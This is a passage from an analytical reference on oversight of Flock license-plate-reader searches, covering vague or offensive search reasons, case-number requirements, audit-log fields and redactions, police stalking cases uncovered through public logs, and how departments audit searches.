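Nearly all the evidence on stated reasons comes from logs that agencies released under public-records laws or in court. In its lawsuit over license-plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that officers had typed "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches in two years. The institute also says nobody noticed when one officer kept entering "la la la la". "Stolen" at least indicates a type of crime, but "inv", presumably short for "investigation", could apply to any search.

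In Joplin, Missouri, a local group that opposes the cameras counted the reasons in the police department's logs. It told The Washington Post that 85 percent were a single word and that less than 3 percent of the searches were linked to a criminal case. A one-word reason can be clear, and the group's examples include "drugs" as well as "suspicious". The lack of case links matters more, because a supervisor checking the searches would have had no case to open for about 97 in every 100.

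Similar entries turn up elsewhere:

- **Nationally**, EFF obtained the records of 11.4 million Flock searches over six months. Wyden (2025), a US senator from Oregon who used the data in a letter to Flock, wrote that more than 14 percent of the reasons consisted of the word "investigation" with no case number. That is about 1.6 million searches. EFF's Dave Maass told the Wisconsin Examiner that another 22,743 consisted only of dots.
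- **In Waukesha County**, deputies logged more than 6,700 searches as "investigation", according to Ban the Cams' *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025), an advocacy site's summary of the Examiner's reporting. They also searched in connection with evictions, which are a sheriff's duty but not a criminal matter.
- **In Alexandria, Virginia**, department policy requires a case number or an adequate explanation. The Institute for Justice, citing audit reports and emails that the *Alexandria Times* obtained, lists at least 56 apparent violations, most of them because the officer had given neither.

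The Alexandria figure is much smaller than the others, but it counts apparent breaches of a rule, found in search records that somebody had looked at. Norfolk's and Waukesha's figures count vague entries, which may have broken no rule. The Alexandria searches ran anyway, so the requirement there was apparently a written rule that the software did not enforce.

A vague reason is poor evidence of misuse. Officers typed "investigation" around 1.6 million times in half a year, and nearly all of them were probably in a hurry. But the habit makes actual misuse harder to spot. In Milwaukee, an officer accused of misusing Flock allegedly logged his searches under "investigation", according to the ACLU of Wisconsin, and the department gave that reason more than 1,000 times in 2025, so his entries would have looked normal. News From The States, which carries the Examiner's work, reports that some of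 the vague terms in Wisconsin logs have appeared in confirmed misconduct cases.

This suggests that a reason field should at least make a stalker's entry stand out from everyone else's. A search without a case number is worth a phone call in a department where every other search has one, but it doesn't help identify misuse where 97 percent of searches lack one.

### Slurs in the reason field

A second EFF analysis shows that agencies paid little attention to each other's entries. Between June 2024 and October 2025, more than 80 agencies entered terms for Romani people, including a slur, as the reason for hundreds of searches, many with no mention of a crime. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered the slur six times while using a Flock feature that finds vehicles traveling together.

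EFF asked some of the departments to explain. Palos Heights, Illinois, said its roughly two dozen searches all concerned one investigation into suspected contracting fraud, but agreed that the wording was unacceptable and promised to educate its staff. Sacramento police said the term reflected an investigative lead and that they had reminded the team to be careful. Fairfax County, Virginia, defended more than 150 searches, arguing that its detectives had to use the identifiers other agencies had already attached to cases.

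Fairfax's argument is weak because the field is meant to explain the search. A case number would have identified the investigation without the ethnic label, and an Irvine, California, police representative suggested using one when EFF called. Some of these departments were probably investigating real thefts and frauds, but the entries can't show whether officers had evidence against a particular driver or were treating an ethnic group as suspects, which is what a reviewer would most want to know.

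The searches covered thousands of other departments' camera systems. EFF found no sign that any of those departments had objected, though it couldn't see private calls between police forces, so a few may have. Still, officers entered the terms for well over a year before an advocacy group raised them publicly.

Standardizing the reason field can make misuse harder to find. A drop-down list would have kept the slur out of the logs, but the same searches would have appeared as "Fraud" or "Burglary", and EFF could not have found them from the stated reasons. Flock's keyword blocks on immigration and abortion searches have a similar drawback, because an officer who learns which words the software rejects will type something else. An agency that adopts a menu should keep a typed explanation alongside it.

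### From a text box to a case number

Flock Safety once required only a registered user and either a reason or a case number for each search, according to slides it prepared for New Mexico legislators. In July 2025, Flock introduced an optional case-number requirement. Wyden found that when an agency turned it on, its officers no longer had to give any reason for searching other agencies' data. Flock stopped allowing this on August 18, 2025, shortly after his office asked about it.

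*What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures* (Colwell, 2025), an email from a Flock executive to police customers, announced on December 9, 2025, that choosing an offense type from a menu would become compulsory, with the change reaching accounts over the following weeks. Thomas's announcement kept the text box as an optional field, which agencies could still make compulsory, although TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason before searching* (2026) describes the menu as a replacement for it. Officers whose agencies didn't make the box compulsory no longer had to write anything in their own words unless they chose "Other".

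On August 13, 2026, about a week after The Washington Post published its investigation, Flock announced that it would make the setting mandatory by the end of the year. Langley said executives had waited because they expected local officials to turn on the optional safeguards themselves, according to *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Post's follow-up story. Isaacs welcomed the requirement but told the Post there was "no reason the system shouldn't have been designed that way to begin with". He also thinks the law should impose the requirement, so that the public doesn't depend on one company. His concern is fair, since Flock's decision doesn't bind departments that search through Motorola, Axon or Leonardo.

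The announcement doesn't define the emergencies in which officers will be able to skip the number.

In early December 2026, Flock required an offense type for every search, as it had for about a year. A case number was required only where an agency had turned on that setting or written the rule into its own policy. In a September letter to Senator Josh Hawley, who was investigating the company, Flock's legal chief had repeated its promise to require case numbers for all searches by the end of the year. The logs discussed above mostly predate the offense-type menu, and none shows how universal case numbers will work.

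### Harder lies against slower searches

Stanley, the ACLU policy analyst, told The Washington Post that a case number should be standard for every search because it could "make lying harder and detection easier", at least in a well-run department that cares. An officer who looks up his girlfriend can type "investigation" as the reason, and nobody can easily disprove the lie. If he has to attach an unrelated case, a supervisor can find the contradiction between the two records without knowing anything about his private life.

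His own organization, the ACLU, was much less enthusiastic when Flock adopted the idea. Its response to the August announcement described the mandatory codes as an ineffective voluntary measure that Flock was now imposing on everyone, and called for independent evaluation. But its examples of failure, such as "hehehe", come from the text box. They show that officers will abuse a field that nobody can check, which is a good reason to prefer a case number. The criticism still applies if the new field accepts any string of characters, or if no one looks up the case.

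Flock has not made clear whether it will check the reasons officers give for searches. Officers must enter a code from their records management system, the software that holds an agency's case files, according to the Associated Press story *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026). The story does not indicate that Flock will verify the code. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* also says it is unclear how the new rules would stop an officer from lying about the reason for a search.

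Police object that restrictions on searches cause delay. Christian Quinn, a former Fairfax County police commander who now advises agencies and technology vendors, told The Washington Post that officers usually need plate information quickly, and that rules which significantly limit plate readers could "chill the use of them altogether". He was responding to proposals to require warrants, which take far longer to get than a case number takes to type, so his point about delay doesn't apply equally to requiring case numbers.

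If finding and typing a case number takes an extra ten seconds, the requirement would have added about 640 hours of work to Norfolk's 230,000 searches over two years, or 320 hours a year. That is around 15 percent of one full-time job, spread across a whole department. At thirty seconds per search, it would be a little under half a job. Either seems a small burden for making each search checkable, though a delay matters more to an officer following a car than the average suggests.

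The new rule may cause more trouble for searches that don't yet belong to any case. An officer who sees a car circling a closed warehouse at 3 a.m. has a legitimate interest in it but no case number to enter. The officer could ask a dispatcher to open an incident, which takes a minute or so and leaves a second record with its own time stamp. How often this would happen isn't known. Joplin's figure of less than 3 percent could mean that officers had case numbers and didn't bother to enter them, or that most searches had no case behind them. If searches without a case are common, the new rule will either stop many of them or create many incident records with little information.

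An emergency exception is appropriate for a kidnapping, but officers could start using it routinely if skipping the case number is quicker than finding it. Supervisors can watch for this by comparing how often each officer uses the exception. That check fails when the administrator abuses the system, and The Washington Post's follow-up noted that in some towns the administrator is the police chief.

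Langley told the Post that he had briefed 100 police chiefs and that all of them supported the changes. The company chose which chiefs to call, during a week of bad publicity, so their unanimity is weak evidence, though it does suggest that few departments consider ten seconds of typing a serious obstacle. Better evidence should already exist, because some agencies have required case numbers since 2025. Langley calls their results promising but gives no figures. The most useful figures would be how many searches each agency ran before and after the change, how many used the emergency exception, and how many of the case numbers matched a real case involving the plate.

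## What the search log records and who can read it

A case number is useful only if somebody later checks the search log. Supervisors can do that, but until recently so could many other people. A single search often reached the cameras of thousands of agencies, each of which received a record of it, and anyone could request a copy from any of them under public-records law. Victims and reporters uncovered several cases of alleged misuse this way. In December 2025, Flock began removing the most revealing details from the copies that other agencies receive.

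### The fields

Flock gives each agency two search logs. The agency's own log covers searches by its staff. The outside-search log, which Flock calls the network audit, covers searches of the agency's cameras by other agencies. The table draws on *How to Request Audit Logs*, a guide from Have I Been Flocked, a website that republishes released logs, and on the changes that Colwell announced to police customers. Individual downloads vary.

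| Field | What it holds | In the outside-search log? |
|---|---|---|
| Search ID | A code for the individual search | Yes |
| Name | The officer's account | Not since December 2025 |
| Agency | Where the officer works | Yes |
| Camera count | How many cameras the search covered | Yes |
| Time frame | The period of sightings searched | Yes |
| License plate | The plate the officer typed | Not since December 2025 |
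| Filters | Vehicle traits, such as color | Not since December 2025 |
| Offense type | The officer's choice from the menu | Yes |
| Reason | The officer's own words | Gone by summer 2026 |
| Case number | A case or incident number, if entered | Yes |
| Search time | When the search ran | Yes |
| Search type | A plate lookup or another kind of search | Yes |
| Text prompt | The description typed into an AI search | Yes |
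| Moderation | Apparently, how Flock's filter treated the prompt | Yes |

When an officer searches for a person or an unidentified car, the text prompt is the main record of the target. 404 Media found that some prompts mentioned a target's race or signs of political affiliation. Prompts can also show what the vendor's employees search for. According to Have I Been Flocked, logs released by Dunwoody, Georgia, include a Flock employee's searches, such as "usps truck" and "fedex truck". These may have been tests or demonstrations, but without the prompts the city would have had little basis for asking about them.

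Neither list covers hot lists. Flock keeps a separate event log of administrative actions, such as adding a plate to a hot list, creating a user, changing network sharing or opening a live camera stream. Reviewers need that log to check hot-list entries.

### What the log leaves out

The log has no field for results. A reviewer can see that an officer searched the past 30 days of records for a plate, but not whether or where the cameras had recorded the car. Running the same search again would show this only until the agency deletes the sightings. Langley announced in August 2026 that Flock's default retention period would fall from 30 days to seven. The shorter period protects drivers, but it will usually prevent a reviewer who reads last month's log from reconstructing what the officer learned.

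The log also doesn't record what an officer does with a result after it appears on the screen. The Washington Post describes a Pennsylvania officer who sent his wife a screenshot of her plate in a plate-reader search, and a Florida officer who video-called his girlfriend to show her footage of herself driving. The women's accounts and messages revealed what the officers had shared. An agency could log downloads and exports, but it couldn't log an officer photographing the screen with a phone.

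The log may also omit searches that the software blocks. Van Pelt (2025) says in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* that Flock doesn't log searches that its filter rejects. If so, a reviewer can't see that an officer entered a forbidden reason, got an error and reran the search a minute later as "Burglary". Logging rejected searches would take almost no extra work and would make the filter much more useful.

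### What "cannot be altered" means

Flock has called its log "immutable" and "tamper-proof". In The Marshall Project's *The Troubling Personal Side of Public Surveillance*, a company spokesperson made the narrower claim that entries can't be changed later, so an officer who abuses the system can't hide it. This promise matters most for catching an officer, and it seems to have held, since none of the known cases appears to involve an officer who deleted or rewrote an entry.

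The promise doesn't restrict Flock, which hosts the log and decides what agencies see in it. In *Setting the Record Straight* (June 2025), Flock Safety's chief executive wrote that every search and its reason is "preserved permanently in the audit trail" of every agency whose cameras the search covered. Within six months, Flock was removing names and plates from those records. The change seems to have applied to old entries too, since van Pelt shows downloads in which searches from 2024 no longer include officer names. Flock says the officer's own agency still has the full entry, but an agency that had relied on its log of outside searches as a permanent record no longer had one.

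Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Van Pelt reports in *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* that between 3 and 7 percent of entries change from one day's download to the next, including their timestamps and supposedly unique search IDs. Have I Been Flocked also noticed that the column counting the devices searched disappeared between November 2024 and February 2025, came back, and later disappeared again. The explanation may be mundane, such as export software that generates new IDs each time. Even so, an investigator who wants to use a log in court needs its entries to stay the same between downloads. Search IDs also matter more now, because an outside agency needs one to ask the officer's department about a particular search.

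An agency can protect itself by downloading its log on a fixed schedule and giving the copy to someone outside the police department, such as the city clerk. The clerk can also record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Flock's software exports logs as spreadsheets covering up to 31 days at a time, so this would take a few minutes a month.

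Flock says it keeps the search log permanently, far longer than it keeps the sightings. In Sarasota, Florida, the police department audited its searches back to December 2020 after an officer's alleged misuse came to light. Long retention matters because many victims learn about the searches a year or more afterward. An agency leaving Flock should probably download the full log first.

### Who can read it

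Administrators can open both logs from a page in Flock's software. But Have I Been Flocked, a site hostile to Flock, says agencies regularly respond to requests for the logs by saying they don't know where to find them, sometimes when an audit policy has been in place for a while. If this is true even occasionally, nobody at those agencies can have been reading the logs.

Reviewing search logs can expose misuse, even by a superior. East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle* reports that the lieutenant in charge of the system noticed hundreds of searches labeled "test" and told the chief deputy in July 2025, a few months after the cameras went live.

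Investigators from outside the agency can also get the records. The Washington Post reported that an investigator from another police department sought a subpoena for Flock's search records in the case of the Wisconsin officer who allegedly checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic. Outside access matters most when the suspect runs the department that holds the log.

Members of the public have to file a records request, and what they get depends on the state and the agency. Some agencies release nothing. WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands* reports that an Indiana sheriff's office claims all its Flock data is exempt under the state's exception for investigatory records. Others release so little that, as Have I Been Flocked puts it, the log shows only that "someone did something at some time for some reason". Flock's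 guide for agencies suggests that they consider redacting plates, reasons and case numbers, negotiating a shorter period, and charging a fee in advance.

Requesters got around this by asking agencies in other states. Suncoast Searchlight's *How we analyzed the Flock license plate reader data* (2025) explains how reporters studied the Florida Highway Patrol's immigration searches using records that police in Danville, Illinois, had released. Florida officials had no say in that release, which covered more than 4 million searches because so many agencies had searched Danville's cameras.

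Requests for other records can be just as useful. A resident of Pflugerville, Texas, found that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's plate data, according to the Institute for Justice. The city shut down and covered its cameras.

### Have I Been Flocked

Van Pelt, a software developer in rural Iowa, built Have I Been Flocked from released logs in which agencies had left the plates visible. Visitors can enter a plate to see whether police searched for it and, if so, when, which officer ran the search and what reason the officer gave. In January 2026, 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that the site held more than 2.3 million plates.

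Its coverage is wide but patchy. Van Pelt (2026), in *FBI Circulates Bulletin*, counts 93 million records but says that those for any given month come from perhaps a dozen of the roughly 6,000 agencies on the network. A dozen logs can still cover many searches because each contains every outside search that reached that agency's cameras, so a nationwide search by an officer in Georgia may appear in a log from Illinois. A search of only the officer's local cameras would probably not appear. A match is good evidence that a search took place, but a plate's owner can conclude very little from a blank result.

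Flock tried to get the site taken offline. A firm working for Flock sent intellectual-property complaints to two of the site's web hosts, calling the site an immediate threat to public safety. Cloudflare, one of the hosts, replied that it had found insufficient evidence of a violation. An EFF lawyer called the complaints bogus because the data came from public agencies. Flock's worry about safety may have been reasonable, but intellectual-property law was a poor way to address it.

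### The Braselton chief

The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, and the woman he allegedly stalked broke up in late 2023. He kept texting her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes of her being there. The Washington Post reports that she put up three cameras around her home, bought a device for finding hidden ones, and asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers. In July 2024 he texted her that he had used a "Flock camera" and promised not to "ever look again".

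Months later she heard about Have I Been Flocked on the local news and looked up her plate. The chief had searched for her and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. The searches for her own car ran for about 13 months, until August 2025, so nearly all seem to have come after his promise. Many took place between midnight and 4 a.m.

She had filed for a restraining order that August, writing that the chief was using the cameras to track her. A judge called his conduct concerning but denied the request because she had no evidence of current stalking. That evidence was in a log held by the chief's own department. The judge suggested that she complain to the local sheriff's office, which passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation. State agents arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died in April 2026 before trial.

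A woman's complaint started the investigation of Braselton's police chief, and the public logs mainly show what an outsider could have seen. Van Pelt's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* reports that the logs list 2,707 searches by the chief, but only 42 different plates and four different reasons, with one plate searched 411 times. Van Pelt worked this out after the arrest, when it was easy to know where to look, and noted that another Braselton officer's record looked more suspicious. A detective tracking a fugitive might also search for one plate many times, but 411 searches by a small-town police chief, many of them in the middle of the night, should have prompted someone to call and ask about them.

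### The Milwaukee officer

Prosecutors alleged that a Milwaukee patrol officer had looked up the plates of a woman he was dating and her former partner 179 times in about two months. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* dates the searches to March 2025. They came to light only through the public log, when the victims typed their plates into Have I Been Flocked. IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* reports that the officer had entered "investigation" as the reason every time, although neither plate was part of an active investigation.

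Prosecutors charged him in February 2026 with attempted misconduct in public office, a misdemeanor. He resigned hours before his first court appearance and pleaded not guilty, but later changed his plea to guilty.

The department's own log had held all 179 of his searches for most of a year. The reason he gave was too common in the log to stand out, but sorting the entries by plate would have grouped his searches together.

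Other people have used the site to find searches that police defend or that investigators are still examining. In Stow, Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive former partner found that he, a police officer, had allegedly been looking her up, according to the Institute for Justice. The department put him on unpaid leave and filed a criminal complaint. In North Manchester, Indiana, a vocal critic of the local police found 63 searches for his plate over about a year, WDRB reports. The logged reasons were his last name, "PATROL" and "Locate". The agencies say the searches were legitimate, and the sheriff's office says its own were meant to keep officers safe during traffic stops. That might explain a search just before a stop, but it is a weak reason to look through a month of someone's travels, as some of the searches did.

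### Cases that reporters found

Reporters have found cases by looking for the same officer and plate appearing together repeatedly in search logs, which the Milwaukee supervisors apparently didn't do.

The Sarasota police department learned of an alleged case of misuse on August 6, 2026, from a USA Today reporter's email. In public records, the reporter had found about 335 searches for a single vehicle, 121 of them in one day. Southworth (2026), in *Sarasota Police Officer Arrested For Misuse of Controversial Surveillance System*, reports that the department put the officer on leave the day after the email, then arrested and fired him about two weeks later. The department had been using Flock's optional software for flagging unusual searches since its release that spring.

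Several others began in much the same way, according to the Institute for Justice:

- **Indian River County, Florida.** A reporter noticed unusual patterns in public search logs. Prosecutors charged a sheriff's sergeant who had allegedly looked up someone he was in a relationship with hundreds of times.
- **Pinellas County, Florida.** Reporters at the news outlet TCPalm noticed patterns in the sheriff's audit data. Authorities arrested a deputy over about 300 searches for a woman he was interested in dating. Meszaros (2026), in *Pinellas deputy faces charges of using Flock cameras to spy on ex-wife*, reports that he had previously arrested the woman, and that the state has since dropped the charges.
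- **Georgetown, Indiana.** A Washington Post reporter spotted the pattern, and police arrested an officer who had allegedly looked up his wife and a male acquaintance of hers.
- **Jefferson Parish, Louisiana.** After a reporter's inquiry, the sheriff's office fired a deputy who it found had searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. She told investigators that she knew about the searches.

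The number of Florida cases probably depends more on where reporters have been reading logs than on how Florida's officers behave. *Vero Beach officer arrested, accused of misusing Flock camera system* (Sutton, 2026) reports that police in Vero Beach, also in Indian River County, arrested an officer in December 2026 over about 360 searches for plates connected to people in his personal life.

Official accounts of a case can leave out a reporter's role. *Former Fort Pierce officer accused of using Flock cameras, police databases* (Romano, 2026) describes an audit that found 382 unauthorized searches by a Florida officer, who now faces four felony counts. The Institute for Justice adds that the case came to light after a media outlet contacted the department. Both accounts can be true, since such a call would naturally prompt an audit. Anyone counting the cases found by audits therefore needs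 to know what prompted each audit.

### The December 2025 redaction

Colwell told police customers by email on December 9, 2025, that the outside-search log would no longer include officer names, plates, vehicle descriptions or typed reasons. The agency that owned the cameras would see the searching agency, the date, the offense type and a search ID. Flock planned the change for the end of January, but one department told a records requester that names and plates had disappeared on December 11. WDRB reported that the change, including the removal of typed reasons, came in the summer of 2026, so Flock may have removed the fields in stages.

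Flock told WDRB that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers by name and had published their contact information alongside details of active investigations. It said nearly 200 law-enforcement leaders had complained. Houston HIDTA's *Law Enforcement Flock Information Published* (2025), a bulletin from a federally backed drug-enforcement program, adds that suspects could learn that police were investigating them and might retaliate against officers or cooperating witnesses. This is a serious concern, even though the newest data on the site in early December dated from late October, according to the bulletin. Someone in a drug ring who finds that a narcotics detective searched for his car weeks ago has still learned something important.

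Critics reply that the change hides stalking by police. Van Pelt argues that outside police departments and victims can no longer spot an officer who keeps searching for the same plate. 404 Media points out that Flock could have left the full log with the agencies and masked plates only in the public copies, but it withheld the details from the police departments too.

The main loss is to the public. Other police departments may lose less than it sounds, since none is known to have objected even to the ethnic slurs in these logs. WDRB says Have I Been Flocked gets the vast majority of its data from outside-search logs, so the change closes off the route the Milwaukee victims used. Anyone worried about an officer must now ask the officer's own department, which in Braselton would have meant asking the chief.

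Reporters kept uncovering cases through the summer and fall of 2026. Some of the searches may predate the change, and agencies' own logs still list officers and plates where state law allows their release. Reporters can still do this work, but they need the cooperation of each department they examine.

Police also responded by making the entries less informative. Houston HIDTA told Flock users to keep search reasons "as vague as permissible" and suggested "Investigation" as an example. It also told administrators to consider excluding states and agencies that release their logs. Vague reasons protect real investigations from outsiders, but they also make legitimate searches look just like the Milwaukee officer's. Requiring case numbers would be better, since a supervisor can learn a lot from a case number but an outsider can learn little.

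### What published plates expose

An unredacted log often poses the greatest risk to the people police searched for. One file that 404 Media obtained lists more than 700,000 searches from June 2025, with plates next to reasons such as "narc", "homicide" and "drug trafficking". A plate may belong to a suspect, a witness, a victim or someone whose car resembled the one police wanted. Other entries concerned protesters and a woman who had self-administered an abortion. If a log were published, an abusive husband could look up his wife's plate and learn that police had searched for her car the day after she asked them for help. He couldn't use the log to track her, because it doesn't show where cars went.

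404 Media and EFF both had unredacted logs for some time and decided not to publish the plates. EFF's lawyer said its policy is not to release data about victims of surveillance. Van Pelt argues that people have a right to know and that the site shows how pervasive the searches are. The site was useful to the woman in Stow because it displays data from the logs, but it does so for anyone who searches, including the man she was hiding from.

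The strongest argument for some central redaction is that a single department can expose other agencies' searches. At least four departments had released completely unredacted logs by January 2026, and each log contained searches by agencies across the country. Redaction by hand can also fail. Police in Alameda, California, published an audit in which the names and searches looked blacked out but anyone could copy the text underneath, according to The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026). The city fixed the file in May 2026, and it now hides officer names, case numbers, legal citations and search terms.

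### Disclosure formats that protect both interests

An agency can release a log that replaces each plate with a consistent code, such as P-0417. A reader can then see that one account searched for one car 411 times without learning whose car it was. Van Pelt's pages on individual officers already show plates this way. Each officer needs a consistent code too, at least until the department has looked into the pattern.

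The codes have to be random. If software ran each plate through a standard public formula, anyone could run every possible plate through the same formula and match the results. There are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, which is few for a modern computer. Codes can also fail when another copy of the log exists. Flock's public portals once gave each officer a consistent ID, but van Pelt says the site still identified officers. Flock then replaced the IDs with the word "redacted", which protected undercover officers but made it impossible to tell whether one officer or fifty had run a set of searches. Publishing the date and a broad time band, such as midnight to 6 a.m., instead of the exact second would make entries harder to match while still showing late-night searches.

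Coded logs would help reporters and auditors, but a woman couldn't use them to find out whether her former husband had searched for her car. Owners could instead prove that a car is registered to them and receive a list of past searches for it. Police could ask to withhold searches tied to an open case for a fixed period, after which they would have to release them or renew the request. Requiring proof of ownership would stop most strangers from requesting the searches for someone else's plate, but not an abuser whose name is also on the registration, so the office handling requests should ask about shared cars and court orders before releasing the list.

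Somebody other than the searching agency should handle those requests and decide on exceptions. A state attorney general's office or an independent auditor could do it if the law gave it the full logs. Flock could also supply the logs directly, since it already holds every entry. This would cost more than posting a spreadsheet, and some requesters would wait months for an answer about a live investigation. But for someone like the woman in Braselton, even a delayed answer would have let her show a judge hundreds of searches.

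## Checking searches by hand

Sample audits are supposed to catch searches like those in Milwaukee and Braselton before a victim discovers them. None of the four agencies that the California State Auditor studied for its 2020 report had audited its users' searches. More departments now audit searches, but these audits range from a sergeant reading 15 log entries to an outside organization looking at screenshots.

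An auditor can confirm in seconds, from the log alone, that an officer filled in the form. To judge whether the search was justified, the auditor has to open the case file. Otherwise, an officer who typed a believable lie will usually pass the audit.

### Who checks, and how often

Even among people without search accounts, choosing a reviewer involves a trade-off. A sergeant may recognize the name of an officer's former wife when an outside auditor would not, but the sergeant may also be the officer's friend. An outsider, such as a city auditor, could draw the sample and sign the report while a sergeant explains unfamiliar entries.

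Police departments don't agree on who should do this or how often. Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader Audit Report* (2025) compares the Texas capital with six other cities:

| City | Who audits | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | The police department's risk-management unit | Every quarter |
| Houston | Plate-reader managers or their designees | Twice a year |
| Fort Worth | Supervisor of the real-time crime center | Once a year |
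| Minneapolis | An independent party | Every two years |
| Seattle | The inspector general's office, with help from a police administrator | Periodically |
| Dallas | Nobody | Never |
| San Antonio | Nobody | Never |

In Houston and Fort Worth, the people who audit the system also manage it. They know it well, but any serious finding would reflect badly on them.

Police in Lexington and Little Rock also audit searches every quarter. Austin's police give themselves 30 days after a quarter ends to finish their audit, so a search made on the first day of the quarter may not be reviewed for four months. The Milwaukee officer made his 179 searches in about two months, so he could have finished before a quarterly audit reviewed any of them. Checking a third as many searches every month would take about as much work and shorten the wait.

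The reviewer should draw the sample at random from the whole log, including searches by the chief and by administrators. If supervisors pick the entries themselves, they may choose searches they remember, which are likely to come from real cases.

### Comparing a search with its case

Take the invented search from the start of this reference, in which Officer 417 looked up a plate for a garage break-in, case 26-01873. A reviewer who checks only the form sees a filled-in offense type, reason and case number, and moves on. A reviewer who checks the justification compares the offense, officer and plate with the case file, and then has more to do:

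1. If Officer 417 didn't work on the case, find out who asked for the search.
2. Compare the time of the search with the officer's shift and with the progress of the case. A search months after the case closed needs an explanation.
3. If neither the plate nor a description of the car is in the file, look up the registered owner and ask the officer how the car came up.

Looking up a car's owner means using another restricted database, so the reviewer should log that lookup too. The officer's search will often turn out to be innocent, since officers follow tips that never reach the report. But an officer will find it much harder to explain why a burglary case led to a former girlfriend's car than to type "Burglary" as the reason for the search.

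The reviewer then records each search that didn't pass and what the department did about it. Most of these will be clerical errors, for which a reminder is enough. An unexplained search needs a prompt conversation with the person who ran it, and perhaps a suspended account while someone looks into it.

Reviewers should also find out how the software creates log entries before they accuse anyone. Police in Surprise, Arizona, announced that an audit had found an anomaly in one officer's use of the system. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Surprise Police officer cleared in license plate reader system review*, the officer had been opening the system through a browser bookmark, which made it look as if the officer kept searching for the same vehicle. The department cleared the officer, who returned to full duty. Its chief was proud of having told the public immediately, and openness is usually good,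 but checking with the vendor's support staff first might have spared the officer the suspicion.

A useful audit report states how many searches were run in the period, how the reviewer chose the sample, what the reviewer compared each search with, and how many exceptions of each kind the reviewer found, so that others can judge how much the result means. Milwaukee police gave the press a sample of their audit results in May 2026, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*. The station had not seen any audit results before, and the release came three months after prosecutors charged the patrol officer.

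### Lincoln's 15 searches

Police in Lincoln, California, do the kind of audit that a small department can manage. *Biannual Flock Audit* (Goin, 2026), a one-page memo from a sergeant to the chief, reviews 15 randomly selected searches and finds that all 15 served a legitimate purpose. In two of them, officers gave an offense type and a reason but left out the case or incident number, so the department emailed its staff a reminder.

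Lincoln checked a random sample of searches and recorded the result in writing, which put it well ahead of the agencies that the state studied in 2020. But the memo doesn't explain how the sergeant decided that a search was legitimate. For the two searches without a case number, the sergeant may have had little evidence except what the officers had typed.

The sample of 15 searches is also too small to show that all of the department's searches were legitimate. If 18 percent of them had been improper, a random sample of 15 would still have contained no improper searches about one time in 20. The figure for missing case numbers is just as imprecise, since two out of 15 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2 percent to 40 percent. Lincoln has no particular reason to suspect its officers, but the audit adds only weak evidence that their searches are proper.

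### Austin's audit of its auditors

Austin's city audit is far more thorough, but most of it isn't about searches. The city council let police resume using plate readers for a trial period starting in March 2024 and told the city auditor to examine the police department's quarterly audits. The council wanted these to measure plates scanned, hot-list matches, arrests and prosecutions, requests to preserve data, requests to share data and their outcomes, plates officers added to the hot list by hand, and policy changes that affected privacy.

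The city auditors checked these figures for the first three quarters. They read all 286 forms that officers had completed after stopping or trying to stop a car because of an alert, and found no unjustified stops. They also found that the scan counts had gaps, some several weeks long, because Flock deleted the data after seven days and police staff hadn't always copied it in time.

The council didn't ask whether officers had good reasons for searching past sightings, but the auditors noticed that some searches lacked the case number that department policy required, and that some appeared to have no reason at all. They didn't publish a count. The department's risk-management staff reviewed how officers used the system and contacted those who seemed to be breaking the rules, but they did this when they had time, with no set method or frequency.

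The police chief accepted the recommendation to make these reviews regular. The department said that compliance was high and that the gaps were mainly in documentation. That may well be true, but it's hard to confirm, because a reviewer has nothing to compare a search with when it lacks a case number.

Starting in late April 2025, the department also required officers to choose a reason from a list, and it asked Flock to block searches without a case number. Flock expected to do this by October. The department's auto-theft sergeants now review police reports along with the search history. This is probably the most valuable change, since a reviewer needs both records to find contradictions between them. However, a lieutenant in the auto-theft unit runs the plate-reader program, so the sergeants are checking a system their own unit manages.

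### Little Rock's 28 searches

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a quarterly audit in Little Rock, Arkansas, found 28 searches in ten days under five different offense types, all of them plausible. A check of the form would have missed this pattern, because a reviewer who saw only one of the entries would have had no reason to question it.

When officers choose reasons from a menu, each search can look ordinary on its own. A reviewer who reads the entries together can see whether the reasons change. Police do sometimes search for the same car repeatedly, but they are normally investigating the same crime each time. If an officer gives five different offenses for one car within ten days, the officer is probably choosing from the menu without much regard for the truth.

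The city redacted the searches in the public version of the audit, which concealed the best evidence that its audits work. There are decent reasons to withhold the plate and the officer's name. The plate could identify the person the officer was looking for, and naming an officer during an investigation is unfair if the explanation turns out to be a browser bookmark. But the city could have hidden those two details and still published the number of searches, the number of days and the offense types.

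The Institute for Justice lists three Little Rock officers who were suspended with pay in October 2026 for unspecified misuse of Flock. Suspension with pay is a step in an investigation, so they may still be cleared.

Other audits have found similar patterns. According to *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* (Shapiro, 2026), an audit alerted the police department in Mooresville, North Carolina, to an officer accused of tracking her boyfriend's ex-wife, and found that she had allegedly accessed the system 31 times. In Georgia, three officers lost their jobs after an internal review, according to a police statement in The Citizen's *3 Fayetteville Police Officers Fired for Misusing the Flock Camera System* (2026).

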